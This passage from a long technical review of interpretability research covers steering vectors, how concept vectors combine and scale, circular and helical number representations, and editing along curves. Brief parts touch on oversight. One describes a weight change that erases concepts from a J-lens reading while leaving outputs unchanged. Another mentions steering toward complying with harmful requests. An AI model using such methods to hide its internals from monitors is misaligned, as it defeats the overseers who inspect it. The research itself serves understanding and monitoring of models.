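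John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, looked for such failures in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Hewitt trained steering vectors for four common tasks in widely used language models. One task was to make responses negative in tone when the prompt asked for something neutral, such as a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop. Another language model judged the tone. Hewitt chose negative tone because ordinary responses are already slightly positive.

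Gradient descent adjusted each vector to make example responses more probable. The training objective also included a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Such a penalty normally keeps a steered model close to its usual behavior.

The first experiment produced a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model for the first task alone, adding α₂v steered it for the second alone, and so on. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of a concept, the four edits would have produced four degrees of one behavior. The second experiment produced two vectors that each steered the model for a different task, but their sum steered it for a third task unrelated to either.

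The design of a transformer allows this. Suppose a later layer reads the amount a of one vector and the amount b of another, and has three neurons that each promote one task.

| Neuron | Formula | First vector only (a = 1, b = 0) | Second vector only (a = 0, b = 1) | Both (a = 1, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | max(0, a − b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | max(0, b − a) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 3 | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

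Neurons can also respond to one particular strength of a single vector. If x is the amount of the vector, the combination

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, returns to 0 at x = 2, and stays there. A copy shifted by 1 peaks at x = 2. At strength 1 only the first combination is active, and at strength 2 only the second is. These neurons are invented, but an MLP layer could contain something like them.

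According to Hewitt, researchers not only test the hypothesis but also draw intuitions about models from it, including the two tenets. The experiments found directions in ordinary models that violate each tenet, so a researcher with a new direction can't assume that doubling it, or adding it to another, will have the expected effect. Hewitt concludes that people who monitor or control models should expect any edit to have complicated effects and rely on thorough evaluations instead of the hypothesis.

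The argument shows that the tenets are not laws. It is less clear how much a researcher should worry about a vector found by another method, because the experiments show that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, gradient descent can adjust 4,096 numbers in a vector, which gives it a lot of freedom to satisfy four tasks at once.

### Whether the vectors are natural

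Hewitt anticipates the defense that the tenets apply only to vectors a model naturally uses, and that optimization can produce vectors that correspond to no concept in the model. He disagrees because he sees no reason to call a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder direction more natural than an optimized one, since an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. He adds that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and have fewer side effects. In the AxBench results, ReFT-r1, which learns its direction, also steered much better than the difference of means. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of naturalness may exist that excludes his counterexamples, but he asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to provide one and show that it does so.

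The point about better steering is the weakest of these because it concerns how well a vector controls the model's output rather than how the model represents concepts. A vector can steer well by activating a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text.

Earlier experiments suggest a definition under which a vector could count as natural for a concept if it meets two conditions. First, in ordinary text, the amount of the vector in the activations varies with the concept, over the same range of strengths that the edit uses. Second, holding that amount fixed stops the concept from affecting the output, as it largely did when Gurnee and colleagues held J-lens amounts at their original values. Hewitt's four-task vector would meet this definition only if ordinary texts of the four kinds lay at four different distances along one line. That seems unlikely, though someone would have to measure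 it. The definition doesn't cover edits that push activations beyond their ordinary range, as strong steering often does.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to learn a vector for each concept and use these vectors to form its predictions. To steer toward several concepts, the researchers add their vectors and rescale the sum to length 1. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1.41, so rescaling reduces each vector's contribution to 0.71. Vectors of equal length do not have equal effects even in this model, so the researchers also calibrate each concept's strength so that its largest effect on any output token reaches the same target.

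Hewitt acknowledges that his experiments do not rule out the weak version of the hypothesis. Some directions may be truly linear, and others approximately linear in some contexts. He claims only that this linearity is not reliable enough for safety work to depend on.

### How far scaling holds

A direction can behave linearly over only a narrow range. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested vectors for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. On prompts that were not about any of the concepts, adding a vector at a strength of 0.3 moved the reading of its own concept the right way for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one, compared with about 26 expected by chance.

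Steering at large strengths moved concept readings in the wrong direction. The researchers tested 12 pairs of a broad and a narrower concept by adding or subtracting the broad concept's vector on texts about the narrower one. At a strength of −1.3, the readings of all concepts rose instead of falling, by 25 to 143 standard deviations for closely related concepts and by 0.8 to 9.5 on average for the others. In both models, the broad concept's reading was lower at a strength of +2 than without steering. At high strengths, vectors of one kind also made the models write in the style of a mathematical derivation.

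Normalization explains part of this. As α grows, the rescaled activation that each layer receives comes closer and closer to a multiple of v alone:

(h + αv) / |h + αv| → v / |v|

The text's own contribution, h, shrinks toward zero, and doubling an already large α changes almost nothing. This explains why an effect levels off, but an effect that reverses must involve other nonlinear steps.

Nobody optimized these vectors to break the tenets, so the reply about naturalness does not explain the reversals. A defender of intensity as scaling can still say that the strengths were far outside the normal range, but that limits the tenet to small edits, and even those were not very precise. On texts about the narrower concept, the broad concept's vector moved the broad concept more than related concepts on average, but the broad concept ranked only 17th to 48th among 136 concepts by median.

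### Steering for several concepts at once

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made an early attempt to combine vectors in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama-2-7b-chat for five behaviors: myopia (preferring small rewards now to larger ones later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. Each vector was the average difference, over about 500 two-choice questions, between activations for answers that showed the behavior and answers that didn't. Used alone, four vectors could shift the model's answers toward or away from the behavior, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

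The researchers then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at a single layer. They tried eight versions: a sum or an average, weighted or unweighted, and added or subtracted. The weights were based on the strengths that had worked best for each vector alone. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction.

The weaker effects are consistent with addition, since averaging five vectors leaves each at a fifth of its strength. The reversals are harder to reconcile with it. Adding the merged vectors generally made the model less opposed to immigration, and subtracting the weighted sum made it more myopic than it was without steering.

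Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better than merging the vectors. For myopia and wealth seeking, it worked about as well as individual steering, but its effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weaker and less reliable. At moderate strengths, the model's next-token prediction accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. But van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for this method and only a few fixed settings for the merged vectors, so the comparison favors separate layers. Hewitt cites this study and a 2026 study by Hong and colleagues as signs that steering for several concepts is not robust, and notes that both propose ways to improve it.

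Overlap between vectors is one source of interference. If the vectors for two concepts are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), their sum is (0.4, 0.8). The dot product of the sum with each vector is 0.4, so each concept gets only 40% of its intended strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that some interference is unavoidable once a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, so steering can be erratic even when researchers have estimated the vectors well.

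Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, removed the overlap between the vectors for personality traits by making them exactly orthogonal, but steering for one trait still affected others and sometimes worked less well than before. The theory of the last layer suggests a reason. To leave other concepts unchanged, an edit has to be orthogonal to the vectors that measure them, and making the editing vectors orthogonal to one another does not ensure this.

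Adding vectors can also move the activation too far. The sum of k orthogonal vectors of length s has length s√k, so four vectors of length 5 move the activation by 10. Averaging them reduces this to 2.5 but leaves each concept at a quarter of its strength. *SYNC* (2026), which reviews earlier methods, notes that these large displacements limit how many vectors can safely be added, and that a method called BILLY averages vectors for this reason. Yet it also describes BiPO, whose summed vectors preserved several behaviors and improved individual scores. BiPO learns its vectors by optimization, and Hewitt cites it as an example of how well such vectors steer. Whether optimized vectors add well evidently depends on what they are optimized for.

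Vectors can also interfere across layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers usually fit each vector to activations from an unsteered model. Once an edit at an early layer changes the activations, a vector at a later layer may no longer point toward its trait, and the text becomes less coherent. Van der Weij and colleagues expected such effects but found them fairly small, so the size of the effects probably depends on the vectors and steering strengths.

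A proposed fix is to let the strengths depend on the activation. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), each attribute has a gate, a small function that reads the current activation h and sets the strength of that attribute's vector:

h_new = h + α₁(h)v₁ + … + αₙ(h)vₙ

When gates trained separately are used together, they receive activations unlike those they were trained on, so the researchers train them jointly for each combination of attributes. This removes much of the advantage of addition, since ten attributes would require separate training for each of 45 pairs and 120 triples.

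Other methods replace addition. *ORBIT* (2026) rotates activations within orthogonal subspaces and requires no training. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents a concept by a matrix that keeps the directions in which its activations vary and shrinks the rest. These matrices have AND, OR and NOT operations. The paper tested AND with multiple-choice questions in which one answer matched both concepts, two each matched only one, and the fourth was neutral.

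This approach works better with concepts that overlap, whereas orthogonal concepts are usually preferred. AND keeps only the directions that two concepts share, so it keeps almost nothing when the concepts are nearly orthogonal. At one layer, views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights had an overlap of about 0.5, more than twice the overlap between political leaning and sentiment, so AND kept more directions for the first pair.

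Some failures to combine vectors may come from a poor choice of layer or strength, so both are worth checking before giving up on plain addition. Even single vectors are sensitive to these settings. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tested vectors for the language of a response, for conciseness and for complying with harmful requests separately before adding them together. The language vectors scored close to zero at the latest layer tested, whatever the strength, while the vectors for the other two attributes generally did well at the second-earliest layer. But if the right settings have to be found by trial and error, the success of two vectors separately is only weak evidence that their sum will work.

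### Which color belongs to which shape

Even a model that obeyed both tenets perfectly would face a further problem. Suppose it represents a picture by adding one vector for each property. A red square and a blue circle give

red + square + blue + circle

Adding the directions for red, blue, square and circle gives the same sum whether the scene contains a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The activation shows which properties are present but not which color belongs to which shape. Psychologists and computer scientists call this the binding problem.

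The model could have a separate direction for every combination, such as "red square". Ten colors and ten shapes would then need 100 directions, and nothing would connect "red square" with "red circle". Language has far more combinations of words and grammatical positions.

Tensor products offer a more systematic solution, in which each shape is a role and its color is the filler of that role. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is a table whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. If red and square are both (1, 0), and blue and circle are both (0, 1), then red ⊗ square has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding the tables for the objects in each picture gives different sums for the two pictures.

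| | Red square and blue circle: first column | Second column | Blue square and red circle: first column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the table by the square's role vector, (1, 0), picks out the first column, which gives the square's color. This column is (1, 0), or red, for the first picture and (0, 1), or blue, for the second. If the role vectors are linearly independent but not orthogonal, a different set of vectors can still recover each filler exactly.

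An edit also has to include the role, which here is the shape. Turning the red square blue requires adding (blue − red) ⊗ square. Turning a red circle blue requires a different vector, (blue − red) ⊗ circle, so a single "blue minus red" vector cannot make both edits.

### Bindings in language models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real activations have this structure. They used 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object. For each language model, they fitted

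h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b

where h is the last-layer activation at the full stop, and the matrix W converts the table, written out as one long list, into an activation. On new sentences, the formula had an R² of 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. For three models designed to represent whole sentences, R² was between 0.90 and 0.94.

These figures are weaker evidence for shared fillers than they may seem. The formula had 256 numbers for each word and 4 for each role, enough to give each of the 159 word-role pairs its own unrelated vector. A good fit therefore shows that the vectors for the pairs roughly add up, but not that "linguist" as a subject has anything in common with "linguist" as an object.

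A better test leaves some pairs out when fitting the formula. Zhang and McCoy removed all sentences with seven of the nouns as subjects or seven others as objects, then tested the formula on those sentences. The average R² for the sentence models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on sentences without the missing pairs. They ran a similar test on small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, replacing each network's internal state with the one the formula predicted. The networks still produced the right sequence 82% to 100% of the time. Both results suggest that fillers are shared between roles, but neither comes from the three large language models.

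For those models, Zhang and McCoy did test whether the bindings affect the output. They used prompts such as "The actor will see the student. The student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". The standard way to change the answer to "linguist" is to copy an activation from a run on the matching sentence about a linguist. They instead calculated the change from the fitted bindings, as the difference between the binding for "linguist" as subject and the binding for "actor" as subject. Across layers and positions, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

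The same account explains why analogies work on whole sequences. In the small networks, the vector for 2, 1, 7 minus that for 3, 1, 0 plus that for 3, 5, 0 should equal the vector for 2, 5, 7, because the 3s and 0s cancel, leaving only the change from 1 to 5 in second place. These analogies were 99.2% accurate, even though the search could also return the three sequences in the question.

On this account, the model still combines concepts by addition, but each vector it adds represents a concept paired with its role, such as "linguist as subject", instead of a concept alone. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis if such a pair can count as a concept. The evidence covers only sentences with one fixed structure, for which the researchers chose the roles by hand. Ordinary text has nested clauses and several people who can each be the subject of a clause, so a test on such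 text would first have to establish which roles the model uses.

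## Concepts that need a circle or a curved surface

A single direction suits a concept that has two opposite values or runs from low to high. The days of the week instead form a cycle, with Monday following Sunday. If a model placed them along one direction, from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be farther apart than any other pair, although they are neighbors. Changing the spacing doesn't help, because both neighbors of the lowest day would have to be the same distance above it, which would put them at the same position.

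### A week on a circle

Two dimensions are enough. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day i at

(cos(2πi/7), sin(2πi/7))

The days then lie about 51 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. "Three days later" is a rotation of 3 × 360/7 degrees, or about 154, whatever the starting day. But the vector one would have to add is different each time:

| Step | Start | End | Vector to add |
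|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | (1, 0) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−1.90, 0.43) |
| Tuesday to Friday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−1.52, −1.22) |
| Friday to Monday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (1, 0) | (1.90, 0.43) |

Moving forward three days could not be represented by adding a single vector in any other arrangement of the days either. Seven such moves return to the starting day, which adding the same nonzero vector seven times cannot do. The same argument ruled out an offset for "opposite".

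A rotation is still a linear operation. Multiplying by the matrix with rows (−0.90, −0.43) and (0.43, −0.90) moves every day forward by three, so a linear map like those Hernandez and colleagues fitted to relations could do it. It is harder when the number of days also varies. If a is the angle of the starting day and b the angle of the step, the first coordinate of the answer is

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

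This multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, which a linear function of the two inputs can't do. Similarly, a linear probe couldn't compute the color of an Othello disc from its owner and the player to move.

### How researchers found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. They started from sparse autoencoders, whose training penalizes active features. An autoencoder tends to learn many directions around a circle and use one at a time, because describing the circle with only two directions would require both at once for most points. Neighboring directions are similar, so the researchers grouped features by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and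 looked at the planes in which the reconstructions varied most.

In GPT-2, this method revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. Mistral had circles for days and months. The researchers also scored each group on whether its points could be split into simpler parts, such as two independent coordinates, rather than relying only on visual inspection. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups. Few other high-ranking groups had an obvious meaning, and it is unclear whether that is because of the models or the method.

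A circle lies in a plane, and linear probes can recover both of its coordinates. Engels and colleagues accept that a circular representation is linear in this sense, but they reject the claim that every concept has only one dimension.

They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so it had formed the circles but could not use them for this task.

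For Mistral and Llama 3 8B, the researchers fitted a linear probe that read the circle's two coordinates from the activation at the word "Monday". They replaced those coordinates with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they moved the point inside or outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. Later layers can therefore use the circle to identify the day, but the experiment doesn't show that they compute the answer by rotating around it.

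### Adding numbers on several circles

Models do seem to add angles when they add ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modeled the activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C turns these nine numbers into an activation. A straight axis combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Here, four circles share one axis.

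In 7 + 8, for example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees on the circle with period 10. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and stands for 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, and their sum of 54 degrees stands for 15. This circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The circle with period 2 makes neighbors easier to tell apart because it puts numbers such as 14 and 15 on opposite sides.

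According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

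To test the first step, the researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the formula's value for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the full activation raised it by 8.34, its first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order didn't work. For the later steps, the formula for the helix of the sum worked better than 27 principal components at some layers of the last position.

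Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs perform the multiplication that adding angles requires. The helix also did worse than principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Lee and colleagues list another spiral, for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

### Months without a twelve-month calculation

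*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converting 14 to February. The model does not rotate around its circle of months, as one might expect.

At layer 18, the researchers located the part of the activation that holds the sum. When they copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying it from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. This copying never made the name of a month more likely. Even when the model gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum (30 for "twenty months after October") and failed only to convert it into a month.

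Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. In this model, each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28, one reading responds to the month, day or hour and the other to the number being added. This may be the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find.

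These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the model gets "August" from a circle but does the arithmetic on other circles. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs. Finding a circle that suits a task is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to compute the answer.

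### Predicting the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes another calculation of this kind, which directly helps Claude 3.5 Haiku predict line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how many more will fit, and whether the next word is too long.

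The model first adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line and represents the running total as a position on a curve. Each sparse feature is active for a limited range of totals, so together the features divide up the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location.

Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how far away the end of the line is. Attention compares positions by taking dot products. If counts lay along a straight axis, the dot product of the count and the line width would keep growing with the count. On a circle, which is a simple example of a curve, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is greatest when they match. If a head first rotates the count forward by the angle that stands for five characters, the dot product is greatest when exactly five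 characters remain.

Finally, the model arranges its estimates of the remaining space and the next word's length at right angles to each other. If r characters remain and the next word has w characters, the word doesn't fit when w is greater than r. A straight line in the plane of r and w separates words that fit from words that don't, so after using curves to compare the two quantities, the model uses a linear boundary to decide whether the word fits.

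The researchers confirmed the mechanism by editing activations, and they found character sequences that disrupt the count. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 also represents the count along a curve, that may be why swapping its internal representations of number words did not move its line breaks.

It is less clear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves for bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves when the value could be computed from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Counting the characters on a line also requires combining positions, so Haiku's curve may not be typical.

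### Position stored as magnitude

Circles and helices still lie in subspaces that a linear probe can find. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a more serious counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that every concept a network uses is a direction. In the experiments, recurrent networks learned to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. Each network reads one symbol at a time and has to keep the whole sequence in a single vector.

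The smallest networks give each symbol the same direction wherever it occurs and use the vector's length to record its position. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and each position has a tenth of the strength of the one before. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part is A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), in which B is largest, and subtracting B leaves (0.01, 0), which is A again. No direction stands for "the third symbol", because the first and third symbols lie along the same line. The researchers call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

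To test this, they replaced one or more symbols in the stored sequence and checked whether the network repeated the edited version. The table shows how often three kinds of edit succeeded in networks of different sizes.

| What the edit assumes | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
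| A separate subspace for each pair of neighboring positions | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position stored as magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly. The small networks probably use magnitude because they lack space. Giving each of the 30 symbols its own direction in every position would take about 300 directions, whereas the onion needs only 30. The larger networks have room for separate subspaces and use them. Edits based on magnitude also work in the larger networks, perhaps because they too store the symbols in a fixed order, which a flexible enough scaling rule can reproduce.

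This refutes the strong version as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weak evidence about large language models because Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They argue that large models are also short of space, because they represent so many concepts in a relatively small residual stream. But an onion representation gives access to its contents only in order, and it is less useful to a transformer because attention can look up earlier tokens directly. Hewitt's steering vector produced a different behavior at each of four strengths, which shows that a large model can respond to magnitude in this way but not that it stores information this way.

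### Editing along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, an edit that moves in a straight line from one value to another leaves the curve. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the center of the circle, where no day lies. The midpoint of the arc is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

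Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, such as "Wednesday", and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is a position along the curve. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two routes are

Straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

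Curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

On the curved route from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight routes, probability often jumped between non-adjacent days, which the researchers call teleportation.

They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far each route took the outputs from that curve. Lower scores mean more natural outputs.

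| Concept | Straight route | Curved route |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved route was 2.8 times better. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the outputs and searched for activations that would make them change naturally. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42.

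The straight and curved routes end at the same activation, so they are equally good at turning Monday into Thursday. The curved route is better only for stopping partway. The scores measure how natural the outputs are, not how accurate.

Stopping partway matters more for quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues gave a language model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's predictions for the next number had roughly the same average and spread as the list. The researchers then tried to raise the predicted average from 300 to 500 by adding part of the difference between the model's mean activations for lists averaging 300 and 700. The average rose, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Moving along the curve of activations for intermediate averages instead kept the spread close to its original 100.

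*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which is about models that generate images, gives a general formula for such edits. A function e finds the position of an activation x along a learned curve, and a function γ converts positions back into activations. An edit of strength α is

x_new = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

Ordinary steering is the special case in which the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, and the edit adds αw. If the curve bends, the vector added depends on where the activation starts.

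*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a nonlinear version of principal component analysis to make curved edits to behavior, and finds that these sometimes work better than straight ones. To explain why, the researchers clustered the activations for one behavior and calculated a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed considerably from the overall one. They would probably differ somewhat even if the behavior had a single direction, because clustering by starting activation also groups texts by random variation, which affects each cluster's vector.

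### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral uses the space between the seven days of the week on its circle, which a smooth curve through seven points doesn't show by itself. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

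Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and reached a different conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts to the clock times. The model represented the hour mainly along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. Given a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Edits of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

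When a prompt made two days equally likely, the activation stayed at the angle of one of them instead of falling in the gap between them, but it moved 21% to 27% closer to the center. In ordinary web text, weekday activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words, which shifts all seven days together. Before the subtraction, the activations looked scattered across the plane, mostly because of this shift.

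Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment at layer 2. Wurgaft and colleagues had edited layer 28 of 32, where mixing two activations fairly directly mixes the two answers. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. This suggests that the model treats the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. The result may not apply to concepts such as color, which have intermediate values.

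### Curves built from linear directions

There is a way to reconcile these shapes with the linear representation hypothesis. Every point on the weekday circle is a weighted sum of two directions:

h = cos θ × v₁ + sin θ × v₂

This sum is ordinary except that the squares of the two strengths always add up to 1. If the strengths varied independently, the activations would fill the plane. Ordinary concept directions can therefore produce a curve when their strengths depend on each other.

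Word statistics could produce such a correlation. Suppose a table of how often days occur together has 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighboring days and 0 for all other pairs. Each entry depends only on how far apart the days are, so the table's eigenvectors are waves around the week. The constant eigenvector, which has the same value for every day, has eigenvalue 2. The pair cos(2πi/7) and sin(2πi/7), where i is the number of the day, has eigenvalue 1.62, and the waves that complete two cycles per week have 0.78. The days therefore differ most along the two coordinates of a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace the geometry of weekdays to the statistics of the training text.

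*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a way to separate the linear and curved parts of an activation. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which the activation can move slightly and still resemble ordinary activations. If a concept is a direction that can be stronger or weaker, its vector lies in the tangent space, because strengthening the concept moves the activation along that vector. A point on a circle around the origin can move only at right angles to its position vector, so that vector lies outside the tangent space.

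For example, suppose the first two coordinates of the activation (1, 0, 2) are a position on a circle and the third is the strength of an ordinary concept. The activation can move along (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Projecting the activation onto these directions gives the linear part, (0, 0, 2), and leaves the curved part, (1, 0, 0).

Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network that had learned both to add numbers on circles and to reconstruct a short list of mostly zero values. Keeping only the tangent part preserved reconstruction and reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder did the reverse. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the content readable with the J-lens was in the tangent part, with exceptions in tasks with known curved geometry. They conclude that most of the interpretable content is linear, but the J-lens is itself a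 linear method for finding words, so it may miss curved content.

The method can also classify a curved shape as linear. Engels and colleagues describe their weekday structure as more like a cone than a circle, because the radius grows with the strength of the representation. If a cone's tip is at the origin, the straight line from the tip to any point on the cone lies along the surface, so the point's whole position vector lies in the tangent space. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their projection is only a heuristic and may miss some curved components.

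The same analysis exposes a weakness in the J-lens, whose vectors depend partly on how the model would respond to activations that ordinary text never produces. Mackey and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, someone could change this part of the response without affecting the model's ordinary outputs. They also trained a small addition to a model's weights that erased concepts from the J-lens readings but left the outputs unchanged. Restricting the J-lens to tangent directions should prevent this, but it made the readings substantially worse.

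### What would separate the two accounts

The shape of a curve can't show whether the model treats it as a single unit or as several directions with correlated strengths. Every point on a curve in a plane has two coordinates, which one can always interpret as the strengths of two concepts. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of how the model uses those coordinates.

One test is to change one strength while holding the other fixed. If the circle consists of two separate concepts, changing one strength should have the same effect whatever the value of the other, but if the circle is a unit, the effect should depend on the resulting angle. The edits by Engels and colleagues favor a unit, since Mistral's answer mainly followed the angle. But many of their edited activations were unlike any the model normally computes, so it would be better to find texts in which the two strengths naturally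 vary separately. Researchers could also train small models on text without the correlation. If the correlation is the only cause of the circle, the activations should spread across the plane.

The number helix has partly passed a test of this kind. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons for period 2, the model shifted probability to neighboring answers that were odd instead of even, or even instead of odd. The model therefore seems to use this period separately from the others. For whole numbers, a circle with period 2 has only two points, on opposite sides, so this part of the helix is an ordinary concept direction that separates odd numbers from even ones.

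## Whether editing activations makes answers more accurate

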